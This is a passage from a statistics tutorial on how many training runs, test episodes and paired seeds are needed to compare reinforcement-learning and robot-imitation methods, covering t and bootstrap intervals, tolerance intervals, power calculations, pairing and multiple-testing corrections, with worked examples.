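$$\bar x \pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the laboratory had stopped after three of its five robot-arm policies, with success rates of 78%, 62% and 86%. The mean is 75% and the standard error is 7.1 points. The multiplier for three runs is 4.30, so the interval runs from 45% to 106%. The laboratory can cut it off at 100% without losing coverage, because no success rate can be higher. With all five policies, the multiplier falls to 2.78 and the interval narrows to the 63% to 85% calculated earlier. With only the first two, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval would include every possible success rate.

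The multipliers have to allow for large errors in the estimated spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true value in 22% of experiments with three runs and 9% of experiments with five.

Unlike the t interval, the percentile bootstrap does not correct for estimating the variance from only a few runs. With five runs, resampling also understates the variance by a fifth on average. A 95% bootstrap interval therefore extends only about 1.96 × √(4/5), or 1.75, standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 2.78 for the t interval. It is about 63% as wide and contains the true mean in about 85% of experiments.

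With three runs, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval always stretches from the lowest score to the highest. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest score three times, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end. The interval misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens in a quarter of experiments if the distribution is symmetric.

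| Training runs | t multiplier | Width of bootstrap interval relative to t interval | Coverage of 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 38% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 91% | 93% |

These figures assume bell-shaped scores, for which the t interval's coverage is exactly 95%.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues prefer the bootstrap by default because it assumes less about the distribution, and suggest the t interval when a plot of the scores looks roughly bell-shaped. But a plot of five scores shows very little about the distribution they come from. With three to ten runs, the t interval is safer because it at least allows for the poor estimate of the spread.

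### Failures that a few runs miss

Rare, severe failures can make an interval over runs too high and too narrow, just as they can for an interval over episodes. In Patterson and colleagues' example from PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs end with very poor performance. At that rate, about 60% of ten-run samples would contain no such failure (0.95¹⁰). In one such sample, four kinds of interval, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap, missed the true mean.

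Another interval, based on Bernstein's inequality, did contain it but covered most of the range of possible means. Distinguishing DQN from a rival algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with this interval, compared with 30 with the bootstrap.

Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval in this case. That seems optimistic, because 36% of 20-run experiments would contain no failure, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 runs. They advise more generally that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed.

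They also recommend tolerance intervals for readers who care about individual runs. A tolerance interval is a range that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a stated share of all future runs. To compute one, the researcher sorts the scores and uses the binomial distribution to decide how many to leave out at each end. This works for any continuous distribution. With few runs, there are none to spare, so the widest available range is from the lowest score to the highest. With 95% confidence, that range contains at least a share β of future runs, where

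$$n\beta^{\,n-1}-(n-1)\beta^{\,n}=0.05.$$

A workshop that will train only once may care mainly about how bad its policy could be. The probability that all n runs fall in the best share β of the distribution is βⁿ. If β is chosen so that βⁿ is 5%, we can be 95% confident that at least a share β of future runs will do as well as or better than the worst run so far.

| Training runs | Future runs between the lowest and highest scores | Future runs at or above the lowest score |
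|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 14% | At least 37% |
| 5 | At least 34% | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 61% | At least 74% |
| 46 | At least 90% | At least 94% |

The lowest of the arm's five success rates was 62%, so the workshop can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of newly trained policies would score 62% or more in a test of 100 episodes. Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs for their tolerance intervals on Mountain Car, the task with the car in the valley. Fifty runs are just enough for a range that covers 90% of agents.

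### Many tasks with a few runs each

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a few runs can be enough if a benchmark has many tasks. They put the scores for all tasks on one scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human's score. Researchers usually summarised these scores by the mean or the median over games. The mean can depend mostly on a few games. For example, two of the algorithms they examined scored more than 50 times the human level on one game. The median leaves out too much, because an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it.

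"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean. For 26 games with five runs each, the researcher pools the 130 scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The paper also recommends a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game.

To test these tools, they simulated smaller experiments by drawing runs from their 100 runs per game. With the median, it took 25 runs per game to establish that one algorithm was better than another when its scores were 25% higher, and 100 runs when they were 10% higher. The interquartile mean required fewer runs and was less biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs, and the expected interquartile mean by 0.006.

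They then checked the coverage of the intervals for another algorithm, DER, with 200 runs per game. The stratified percentile intervals had good coverage from about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Intervals for single games had much worse coverage, which was still below 95% for many games with 30 runs.

Having many tasks makes the interval more reliable. Suppose the summary is the mean over 26 games whose scores are normally distributed and equally variable. The errors in the 26 estimates of spread largely cancel out, so the large t multiplier is no longer needed. But resampling still understates the variance within each game, by a third with three runs and a fifth with five. As a result, the 95% interval covers the true mean in about 88% of experiments with three runs per game, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Multiplying the interval's width by √(n/(n − 1)), where n is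 the number of runs per game, removes most of the remaining error. With three runs, this factor is 1.22.

This advantage exists only if a separate policy is trained for each task. If one robot policy performs all 26 tasks, five training runs give only five independent results, and the multiplier is again 2.78.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are much less encouraging in *Position*, where they advise against trusting bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and treated those results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments from the results at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task. When all tasks counted equally, the intervals reached the intended reliability only at 50 or 100 runs (the text and a figure caption differ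 on which).

The two studies set different standards for success. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether an interval for one algorithm contained the true value in 95% of experiments. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to contain their true values at the same time. They divided the permitted 5% error by 112, the number of algorithms times the number of tasks, so each interval had a nominal confidence of about 99.96%. With 10,000 resamples, the ends of such an interval depend on roughly the two most extreme resamples on each side, where a bootstrap from a few runs is least reliable.

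The two studies also scored algorithms differently. Jordan and colleagues used the mean because they wanted to include the runs that went badly. They also divided each algorithm's score by the average scores of the others, while Agarwal and colleagues used fixed reference points. A ratio becomes unstable when the algorithm in the denominator performs barely above the minimum. If all the scores had followed a bell curve, ten runs should have been enough even at this strict standard, so skewed scores or unstable ratios probably caused much of the failure.

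Both findings can be right. When agents are trained separately on each of 26 games, ten runs per game can give a reasonable interval for one algorithm's interquartile mean, but ranking eight algorithms by their mean scores takes many more runs. Even accurate intervals may be too wide to rank algorithms. With 100 runs per task, Jordan and colleagues' intervals had an average width of 0.15 on a scale where most scores lay between 0 and 1. The best algorithm was easier to identify with more tasks and, usually, with fewer algorithms to compare. When the top algorithms had similar scores, identifying the best one took hundreds or thousands of runs.

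They also tried choosing the task weights so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. These intervals were reliable with far fewer runs, but only because they were so wide. Identifying the best algorithm this way could take 1,000 runs or more per task.

Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for collections of tasks, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, but warn against using it to make up for too few runs of one task. Suppose one of the arm's five policies had succeeded in 10% of episodes instead of 62%. The mean would drop from 74% to 64%, but the interquartile mean, which here leaves out the best and worst runs, would stay at 74%. It would hide a failure that matters to a workshop with a one-in-five chance of getting that policy. In Patterson and colleagues' own experiments, DQN failed badly in a small share of runs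 on nearly every task, for example by learning to jump off a cliff in every episode.

Researchers sometimes report only the best of several runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A user can also train five times and keep the best policy, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this is a different method, and that five runs provide only one example of it. Reporting the best evaluation within a run can also change which algorithm appears better. CURL appeared to beat DER partly because its developers reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

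### How many runs does a gap need?

Before training anything, a laboratory can estimate how many runs a comparison requires. Let σ be the standard deviation of run scores for each method, including the noise from test episodes, and let δ be the smallest gap worth finding. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate that detects the gap in 80% of experiments, the number of runs per method is

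$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 controls false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection (the power). If σ is 5 percentage points, detecting a gap of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and a gap of 2 points takes 99. The t test takes about one more run per method because it also estimates σ.

Reversing the calculation shows what a typical study can detect. The table takes the t test into account. The 60% example gives a standard deviation of 11 points with 100 test episodes per policy.

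| Runs per method | Gap detected in 80% of experiments, σ = 5 points | Same, σ = 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 points | 34 points |
| 5 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 7 points | 15 points |

Three or five runs can establish only large improvements. Failing to detect a smaller one is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. On Atari 100k, the advantage of SPR over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but became significant when Agarwal and colleagues added more runs.

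The formula needs an estimate of σ, usually from a pilot study. Colas and colleagues compared two ways of adding randomness to DDPG's exploration, with five pilot runs of each. The average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, while the bootstrap interval for the difference between the averages excluded zero.

They calculated that five runs each would miss a real gap of that size 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 19%. With ten new runs each, both tests detected a difference. Their calculation was for a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage in only one direction. The two-sided formula gives 12 runs.

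A pilot of five runs can easily give the wrong number of runs, because it may underestimate σ. In another example from Colas and colleagues, 17 runs were needed, but a pilot that underestimated σ by 40% would have given 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most studies have in total. A laboratory that can't run that many should plan for a larger σ than its pilot gives.

The pilot gap is also a poor choice for δ, because laboratories tend to continue with ideas that looked good in the pilot, and some of those looked good only by luck. A better choice is the smallest improvement that would matter in practice.

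Reveron-Fonseca made the same kind of calculation for the grid-world agents with and without memory. Both kinds used the same seeds, so the calculation uses the standard deviation of the difference within each pair, and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. The published counts imply that this standard deviation is about 11.6 points. They are based on the normal distribution, so the last column of the table shows roughly how many pairs a t test needs.

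| True gap | Published number of paired seeds | Pairs needed with a t test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 5 |
| 10 points | 11 | 13 |
| 5 points | 43 | 45 |

The correction matters most at the top of the table, where a t test on three pairs would detect a 20-point gap in only about 40% of experiments, not 80%.

These counts are higher than the 16 runs per method calculated above for a 5-point gap, because the grid-world scores vary more. Each kind of agent had a standard deviation of 8 to 9 points between seeds, so the formula for separate seeds gives 45 runs of each kind.

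The number of seeds needed also depends on what the researcher measures. To find a 10-point difference in the share of agents that "acquired" the task, a noisy yes-or-no result, Reveron-Fonseca would need 93 paired seeds instead of 11. Only 3 are needed with the area under the learning curve, but a gap in that measure can mean faster learning instead of better final performance. Claims about new maps require more seeds than claims about the original 64. An interval of ±5 points around the gap takes 178 seeds for new maps and 21 for the original ones.

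### More runs or more episodes?

A fixed budget can pay for many runs with a few test episodes each or a few runs with many episodes. Suppose that one training run, including the recording of its demonstrations, costs as much as C test episodes. If the laboratory trains n policies and tests each from m new start states, the total cost in episodes is B = n(C + m). Write V_run for the variance from demonstration sets and seeds together, and V_ep for the variance from start states and the remainder. The variance of the average is then

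$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{run}}+\frac{V_{\text{ep}}}{m}\right)=\frac{1}{B}\left(C\,V_{\text{run}}+V_{\text{ep}}+m\,V_{\text{run}}+\frac{C\,V_{\text{ep}}}{m}\right).$$

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m=\sqrt{C\,\frac{V_{\text{ep}}}{V_{\text{run}}}}.$$

In the 60% example, V_ep is 0.23 and V_run is 0.010. If a run uses as much of the budget as 400 episodes, the best number of episodes per run, m, is √(400 × 23), or about 96. This number doesn't depend on the total budget, so a larger budget should go toward more runs, each with the same number of episodes.

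The table below shows several ways to divide 5,000 episodes among training runs. The last column is the standard error times the t multiplier for that number of runs.

| Episodes per run | Runs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 5.2 points | ±12 points |
| 50 | 11 | 3.6 points | ±8 points |
| 96 | 10 | 3.5 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | 8 | 3.7 points | ±9 points |
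| 1,000 | 3 | 5.8 points | ±25 points |

Using 50 to 200 episodes per run works almost equally well across that range, so a rough estimate of the variances and the resources needed for training and testing is enough. Testing three policies 1,000 times each is by far the worst choice, because three runs also require the largest multiplier.

The right value of C depends on which resource is scarce. Training can run overnight unattended, but someone has to supervise a real robot. If the operator's time is the limit, C mainly reflects the time needed to record a run's 50 demonstrations. One demonstration takes about as long as one test episode, so C is about 50 and the best m is 34.

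In simulation, a test episode may take almost no time compared with training. Reveron-Fonseca's computer took five or six minutes to train an agent but only about a minute to play more than 2,000 test episodes. Testing each final agent three times instead of once reduces the number of paired seeds needed for a 5-point gap from 43 to 36. This saves 14 training runs and adds a few seconds of testing per agent.

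If all policies share one panel and the claim is about new start states, the best number of positions is larger. Splitting V_ep into its start-state part V_S and remainder V_R gives

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{C\,V_R+B\,V_S}{V_{\text{run}}}}.$$

With the earlier values of 0.05 and 0.18 and the same budget, the best panel has about 180 positions. In this case the best size depends on the budget, because part of any extra money should go into a larger panel.

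### When only one run is affordable

After a single run, the laboratory can report an interval for the policy score and limit its claim to that policy. This is often enough for a demonstration. Patterson and colleagues note that if no method has solved a task before, a single success shows that a solution is possible, even without a comparison to other methods. Jordan and colleagues suggest describing benchmark results from few runs as examples of possible outcomes rather than as evidence for a ranking.

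To draw conclusions about the method, the laboratory has to use an estimate of the variation from elsewhere. If earlier experiments suggest that success rates vary across demonstration sets and seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a policy that succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes gives an approximate interval of 38% to 82% for the method. The interval for that policy alone would be about 50% to 70%. The wider interval depends on the earlier estimate, which can be badly wrong for a different task or amount of training, so it helps to show how the interval changes if the standard deviation is, say, 5 or 15 points.

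A laboratory that can train a large network only once may also be able to train a small one 20 times on a simpler version of the task. The results apply only to the small network, but they can show whether the proposed improvement works there more often than chance would explain. The laboratory can then use the full-size run to check that nothing goes obviously wrong at scale.

Jordan and colleagues also suggest asking questions that researchers can answer with a single run. A researcher can pause training, save the agent, change one part of the algorithm and continue for a short time. They then measure the effect, restore the saved agent and try another version. This could show, for example, which way of exploring makes the agent's predictions of future reward more accurate. Each trial takes far less computing time than a full run, so the researcher can repeat it with different random draws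 and from several points in training. But every trial starts from the same agent's history, so the differences may not be the same in another training run.

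## When does pairing sharpen a comparison of two training methods?

With only a few training runs per method, one method can look better because it received better recordings or luckier seeds. Pairing removes part of this problem by giving both methods the same conditions and analysing the differences between their scores. Suppose the laboratory trains a new method on the same five demonstration sets that produced the arm's five success rates, and tests each new policy from the same 100 positions as the old policy trained on the same set.

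| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 78% | 62% | 86% | 70% | 74% | 74% | 8.9 points |
| New method | 90% | 80% | 91% | 71% | 83% | 83% | 8.2 points |
| Difference | 12 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 points |

Both methods did best with set 3 and below average with sets 2 and 4. Subtracting one method's score from the other's on each set removes any effect the set has on both equally, so the differences vary less than the scores.

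### Why the gain depends on correlation

Let A and B be the two methods' scores in one pair, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. Their correlation ρ is positive if the methods tend to do well in the same pairs. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(B-A)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big((B-\mu_B)-(A-\mu_A)\big)^2\big]=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

and averaging over n independent pairs divides this by n. With separate runs the last term is zero. If both methods have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the average gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with pairing and 2σ²/n without it.

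| Correlation | Standard error relative to separate runs | Separate runs per method as precise as 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 122% | 7 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 50 |
| 0.95 | 22% | 200 |

The arm's scores have a correlation of 0.71, and pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 5.4 points to 2.9.

Pairing has a small drawback because n differences give a less precise estimate of the spread than 2n separate scores. With five pairs, the t multiplier is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.3 before pairing narrows the typical interval. With ten pairs, a correlation a little over 0.1 is enough.

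Simulation researchers call the deliberate sharing of random draws "common random numbers". *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) applies the technique to training language-model agents, traces it to 1953, and gives an example where it does not reduce variance.

### Demonstration sets, seeds and start states

Two methods can share demonstration sets, training seeds and start states, and each contributes to the correlation in its own way.

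A demonstration set has an effect common to both methods and an effect specific to each, and pairing cancels only the common effect. For example, the pause at the start of Cowling's recordings stopped Diffusion Policy from moving but didn't stop ACT. If only some sets contained the pause, the gap between the two methods would change from set to set.

Both methods also need several shared sets. With one set per size, as in Cowling's study, that set's specific effects are present in every comparison at that size, whatever the seed. Guo and colleagues avoided this when they compared Diffusion Policy with a recurrent network, by using eight seeds that each chose their own demonstrations. They also trained all the sets of a seed on one machine, with one exception in the main task, where the mixture of operators and the machine changed together. (If the sets overlap, the paired differences are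 correlated with one another and need the correction described earlier, which *Beyond Differences* (2026) applies to pairs of learners.)

Sharing a training seed helps only if the seed determines the same random events in both methods. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), the seed determined which images a system learned from and in what order, so every method received an identical stream. Shared initial weights can also correlate the two methods' results, though networks of different shapes can't share them. Cowling gave all ACT policies with the same seed the same initial weights, whatever the number of demonstrations. Across the five demonstration-set sizes, the policies from seed 0 succeeded in 19 of 50 episodes, compared with 27 or 28 for each other seed. That suggests a shared effect of the seed, but the evidence is weak (p =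 0.03 on the ten shared placements and 0.07 over all placements).

Sharing start states cancels differences in difficulty. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) works out what happens when two robots share only a fraction p of their starting configurations. With K configurations per robot and J attempts at each, the variance of the gap is, in the notation used here,

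$$\frac{2}{K}\left[(1-p)\,\sigma_S^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{J}\right].$$

When the robots share every configuration, only the noise of the attempts remains. The formula assumes that a hard configuration is equally hard for both robots. If it isn't, some of the variation between configurations remains even at p = 1. The paper also warns that developers may adapt their systems to a test set they know in advance, so benchmark designers may want to keep some configurations unshared.

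The next table uses the variances from the 60% example, with five runs per method and 100 fresh positions per run. It assumes that three-quarters of the set variance affects both methods alike.

| What the methods share | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 points |
| Start states | 6.9 points |
| Demonstration sets | 5.5 points |
| Demonstration sets and start states | 5.3 points |
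| Both of these and seeds, if half the seed variance is common | 4.6 points |

Start states matter little here because each method already runs from 500 different positions. They matter much more when all of a method's runs use the same panel of positions. With fifty runs per method and panels of 100 positions, the standard error of the difference between the methods is 3.8 points if each method has its own panel and 2.2 if they share one.

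### Shared seeds without shared randomness

The seed fixes a program's sequence of random numbers, and each request takes the next number. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* how this stops pairing from working in simulations of epidemics. If a researcher adds a placebo vaccine that does nothing, the program still draws a number for each recipient to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later event then receives a different number than it would have without the vaccine, so different people fall ill even though the seed and the disease are the same.

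The same thing happens in training. If the new method's network has more weights, initialising it uses more random numbers, and a simulator that draws from the same sequence will then produce different start states. Drawing the demonstration order, the initial weights and the start states from separately seeded sequences prevents this. Buffalo and colleagues go further and compute each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, so an extra draw elsewhere has no effect.

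Even when seeds are shared correctly, paired episodes may still differ. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reran an unchanged robot policy on 16 episodes with the same seeds. The policy succeeded 8 times in one round and 14 in the other, and a paired test gives p = 0.031 even though the policy was the same in both. An earlier audit had found that the first camera images could differ between episodes with equal seeds. The cause is unknown, but the paper lists simulation on graphics processors as a suspected cause.

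In published experiments, the gain from pairing ranges from none to very large. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used an economic simulator in which a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement. In one version, the government learned to set taxes and spending. In the other, it could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds under three objectives: raising output, reducing inequality, or both. The correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

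Under the combined objective, basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change is −0.052 to −0.027. Analysing the same 44 runs as if they were independent gives −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Judging by the widths of these intervals, it would take roughly 900 independent runs to match the precision of the 44 paired runs.

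Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government towards one of a few kinds of tax policy, and that adding basic income only adjusts that policy. For output under the combined objective, the median distance between two versions with the same seed was about 6% of the variation across seeds. The two versions used the same algorithm and differed only by one extra action, so these correlations are probably close to the best one can expect. Sharma notes that the gain from pairing shrinks if the algorithms use their seeds for different random processes.

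In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) did not pair their training runs. They compared five interfaces, or ways of converting a policy's outputs into movements of a simulated robot arm, on three assembly tasks, with ten training runs for each combination of interface and task. Every combination used seeds 0 to 9, but they state that these labels did not create common random streams across the interfaces. They therefore treated all the policies as independent, and their bootstrap draws the ten policies for each interface separately.

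If runs with the same label had nothing in common, pairing by label would still have been valid on average, but a t interval would have been about 8% wider. If the seeds did create some positive correlation, the published intervals are wider than necessary.

Other experiments with shared seeds suggest that small gains from pairing are common. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained one agent that has to discover a hidden trigger in its environment and another that can observe the trigger's state from the start. Both agents used the same 50 seeds, which set their environment's randomness in the same way. On a simulated medical task, their final returns were 83.6 (83.5 to 83.8) and 83.7 (83.6 to 83.9). If the runs were treated as independent, the difference would have an uncertainty of about 0.2 either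 side. The paired interval, −0.3 to 0.1, is just as wide. On a traffic task, pairing reduced the uncertainty from about 0.4 to 0.3. Pairing probably helps so little because the same random numbers apply to different situations once the two agents choose different actions.

Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world agents with and without memory also shared seeds, but the correlation between their results was close to zero, so pairing hardly reduced the number of runs needed in the earlier calculation.

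A laboratory should decide whether to pair before seeing the scores, based on the design of the experiment. Five pairs give a very imprecise estimate of the correlation, since unrelated scores will show a correlation beyond ±0.88 in 5% of experiments. Running both the paired and unpaired analyses and reporting the smaller p-value also produces too many false positives.

When two methods share only some of their conditions, a bootstrap can pair just the shared ones. *JEDI* (2026), a study of robots that imitate demonstrations supplied at test time, bootstraps its results by drawing training seeds separately for each method but using the same draws of tasks, demonstrations and object layouts for both.

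### Five pairs and four tests

The arm's five differences are 12, 18, 5, 1 and 9 points. Four common tests give three different p-values.

| Test | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t test | 9/(6.5/√5) = 3.09 | 0.037 |
| Unpaired t test (Welch) | 9/5.4 = 1.66 | 0.14 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 2/32 | 0.0625 |
| Exact sign-flip test | 2/32 | 0.0625 |

The paired t test divides the average difference between paired scores by the standard error of that difference. Its 95% interval for the gap is 0.9 to 17.1 points. Welch's test does not use the pairing, so its standard error includes the variation between demonstration sets, and its 95% interval is −3.5 to 21.5 points.

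The Wilcoxon test replaces each difference with its rank in size. Here the ranks are 4, 5, 2, 1 and 3. If the methods were equally good, each rank would be equally likely to favour either method, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are the observed one, in which all five ranks favour the new method, and its opposite. Together they have a probability of 2/32.

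The sign-flip test does the same with the differences themselves, which add up to 45 points here. Again, only two of the 32 sign patterns give a total at least this far from zero.

With n pairs, neither test can give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, however large the differences are. That minimum is 0.0625 for five pairs, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports comparisons with five seeds on six kinds of neural network. Its method beat the best competing method of its type on all five seeds for every kind of network, by average margins from 2.3 to 13.4 points, but all six p-values are 0.0625.

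The t test has no such minimum. *PolicyLong* (2026) compared two ways of preparing long training texts for a language model, using three shared seeds. The average gain was 1.67 points, and the paired t test gave p ≈ 0.004. A sign-flip test on three pairs can't give a p-value below 0.25. The t test's p-value is much smaller because the test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and three differences are too few to confirm that.

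The exact tests still make an assumption, though a weaker one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that the sign-flip test requires differences that are symmetric around zero when there is no effect, and equal averages don't guarantee this. If a new method usually gains a little and occasionally fails badly, the two averages can be equal while most differences are positive.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the Wilcoxon test as the default replacement for the paired t test when normality is in doubt. That is poor advice for a study with five runs, because the test can't reach significance at the 5% level with so few. A percentile bootstrap of the differences doesn't solve the problem. If all the differences are positive, every resample has a positive average, so the interval excludes zero however few pairs there are.

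### Five hundred episodes but one training pair

Pairing by episode is appropriate for comparing two finished policies, and McNemar's test does this for success-or-failure outcomes. It is a mistake when the conclusion is about the training methods.

Suppose the laboratory trains one policy with each method on the same demonstration set and runs both from the same 500 positions. Only the new policy succeeds at 95 of them, and only the old one succeeds at 55. The gap in success rate is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 and a p-value near 0.001. This is strong evidence that the new policy is better than the old one. To compare the methods, however, the laboratory has only one difference, from one demonstration set and one run of each method, and it can't compute a standard error from a single difference.

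The 500 pairs can be misleading. With the earlier variances, if the two methods were equally good and shared three-quarters of the set variance, the true success rates of two such policies would still typically differ by about 10 points, and an observed gap of 8 points or more would occur in over 40% of experiments.

*Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) correctly says that its intervals describe only uncertainty across initial conditions for the reported policy. It computes them by drawing 200 or 400 matched episodes with replacement, using the same draw for both configurations. To support a claim about a method, the researcher first averages all the episodes of each policy and then pairs the averages. *PAVE* (2026), another robotics study, follows this rule. For one comparison, it trains three seeds per task and method, tests each in 100 trials, and reports a sample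 size of three, although the policies share their test conditions.

Checkpoints from one training run don't count as extra runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* averages over checkpoints within each seed before comparing seeds, and notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 training seeds.

### Overlapping intervals don't show equality

The old method's 95% interval is 63% to 85%, and the new method's is 73% to 93%. These intervals overlap for most of their length, yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Separate intervals include the variation that both methods share, so they can't show how precisely the experiment measured the difference.

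Overlapping intervals can be misleading even without pairing. Suppose two independent averages differ by 8 points and each has an interval of ±5 points, so the intervals overlap by 2 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, rather than 10. The interval for the difference is about 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise computing an interval for the difference whenever two intervals overlap.

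An interval that includes zero does not show that two methods are equal. The unpaired interval of −3.5 to 21.5 points is compatible with no improvement and with an improvement of 20 points. To support a claim of equality, a researcher chooses the largest gap that would not matter in practice and checks that the whole interval is within that distance of zero. The interval of −0.3 to 0.1 from Corazza and colleagues passes this check if the chosen gap is one point.

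### Many tasks and many comparisons

With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false positive within 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) gives the formula. For m p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the adjusted value at rank j is

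$$\tilde p_{(j)}=\min\Big\{1,\ \max_{\ell\le j}\,(m-\ell+1)\,p_{(\ell)}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the laboratory compares its methods on four tasks.

| p-value | Bonferroni (× 4) | Holm multiplier | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.016 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 0.012 | 0.048 | 3 | 0.036 |
| 0.021 | 0.084 | 2 | 0.042 |
| 0.040 | 0.160 | 1 | 0.042 |

Bonferroni finds differences on two tasks and Holm on all four. Holm can use smaller multipliers because, after it rejects one hypothesis of no difference, at most three true ones remain. If that rejection was wrong, a false positive has already occurred, and later ones don't count as additional failures. Neither method requires independent tests, which matters when one policy performs all the tasks and a lucky run raises several scores together.

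After correction for even a few comparisons, an exact test with few pairs may be unable to reach significance. The next table shows how many pairs a sign-flip or Wilcoxon test needs to reach it when every pair favors the same method.

| Tests in the family | Smallest number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 24 | 10 |
| 290 | 14 |

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) declares eight Wilcoxon tests, each on seven pairs, as one family. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0156, which either correction would raise to 0.125. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) also has seven pairs, and reports unadjusted p-values for several measures and rival methods. Correcting for only four tests would have made significance at the 5% level impossible. *GraphNetz* (2026), which compares networks that learn from graphs,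 used ten seeds. The paired t test and the Wilcoxon test both found the same ten of 18 differences significant after Holm's correction. With five seeds, the smallest adjusted Wilcoxon p-value would have been 0.375.

The researcher has to decide which tests form a family before seeing which ones succeed. *Measure First, Then Allocate* fixes each family in a registered analysis for this reason. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) doesn't correct for multiple comparisons but says that several marginal results would lose their significance if it did. In Sharma's study, four of the 12 paired intervals exclude zero. The two showing lower wealth inequality would easily survive a Bonferroni correction, but the other two, for income inequality and taxes, would not.

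Researchers who only want to know which method is better overall can avoid the problem by averaging each policy's scores over the tasks, computing one difference per training pair and running one test.

### Significance tests or effect sizes?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of using significance tests. They object that tests sort results into significant and not significant, that readers take a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect, and that with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant. The division can also be arbitrary: in the arm example, the same five differences are significant by a t test but not by a sign-flip test.

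The argument for testing is that fixing the test and threshold in advance limits how often a useless method passes. An interval does not provide this limit if the researcher picks the most favourable of 12 comparisons. Sangwan and Zhang give 12 intervals and state that they are not a joint family of tests. If the intervals were independent and each had exactly 95% coverage, at least one would miss its true value 46% of the time. Many readers also use an interval as a test by checking only whether it includes zero.

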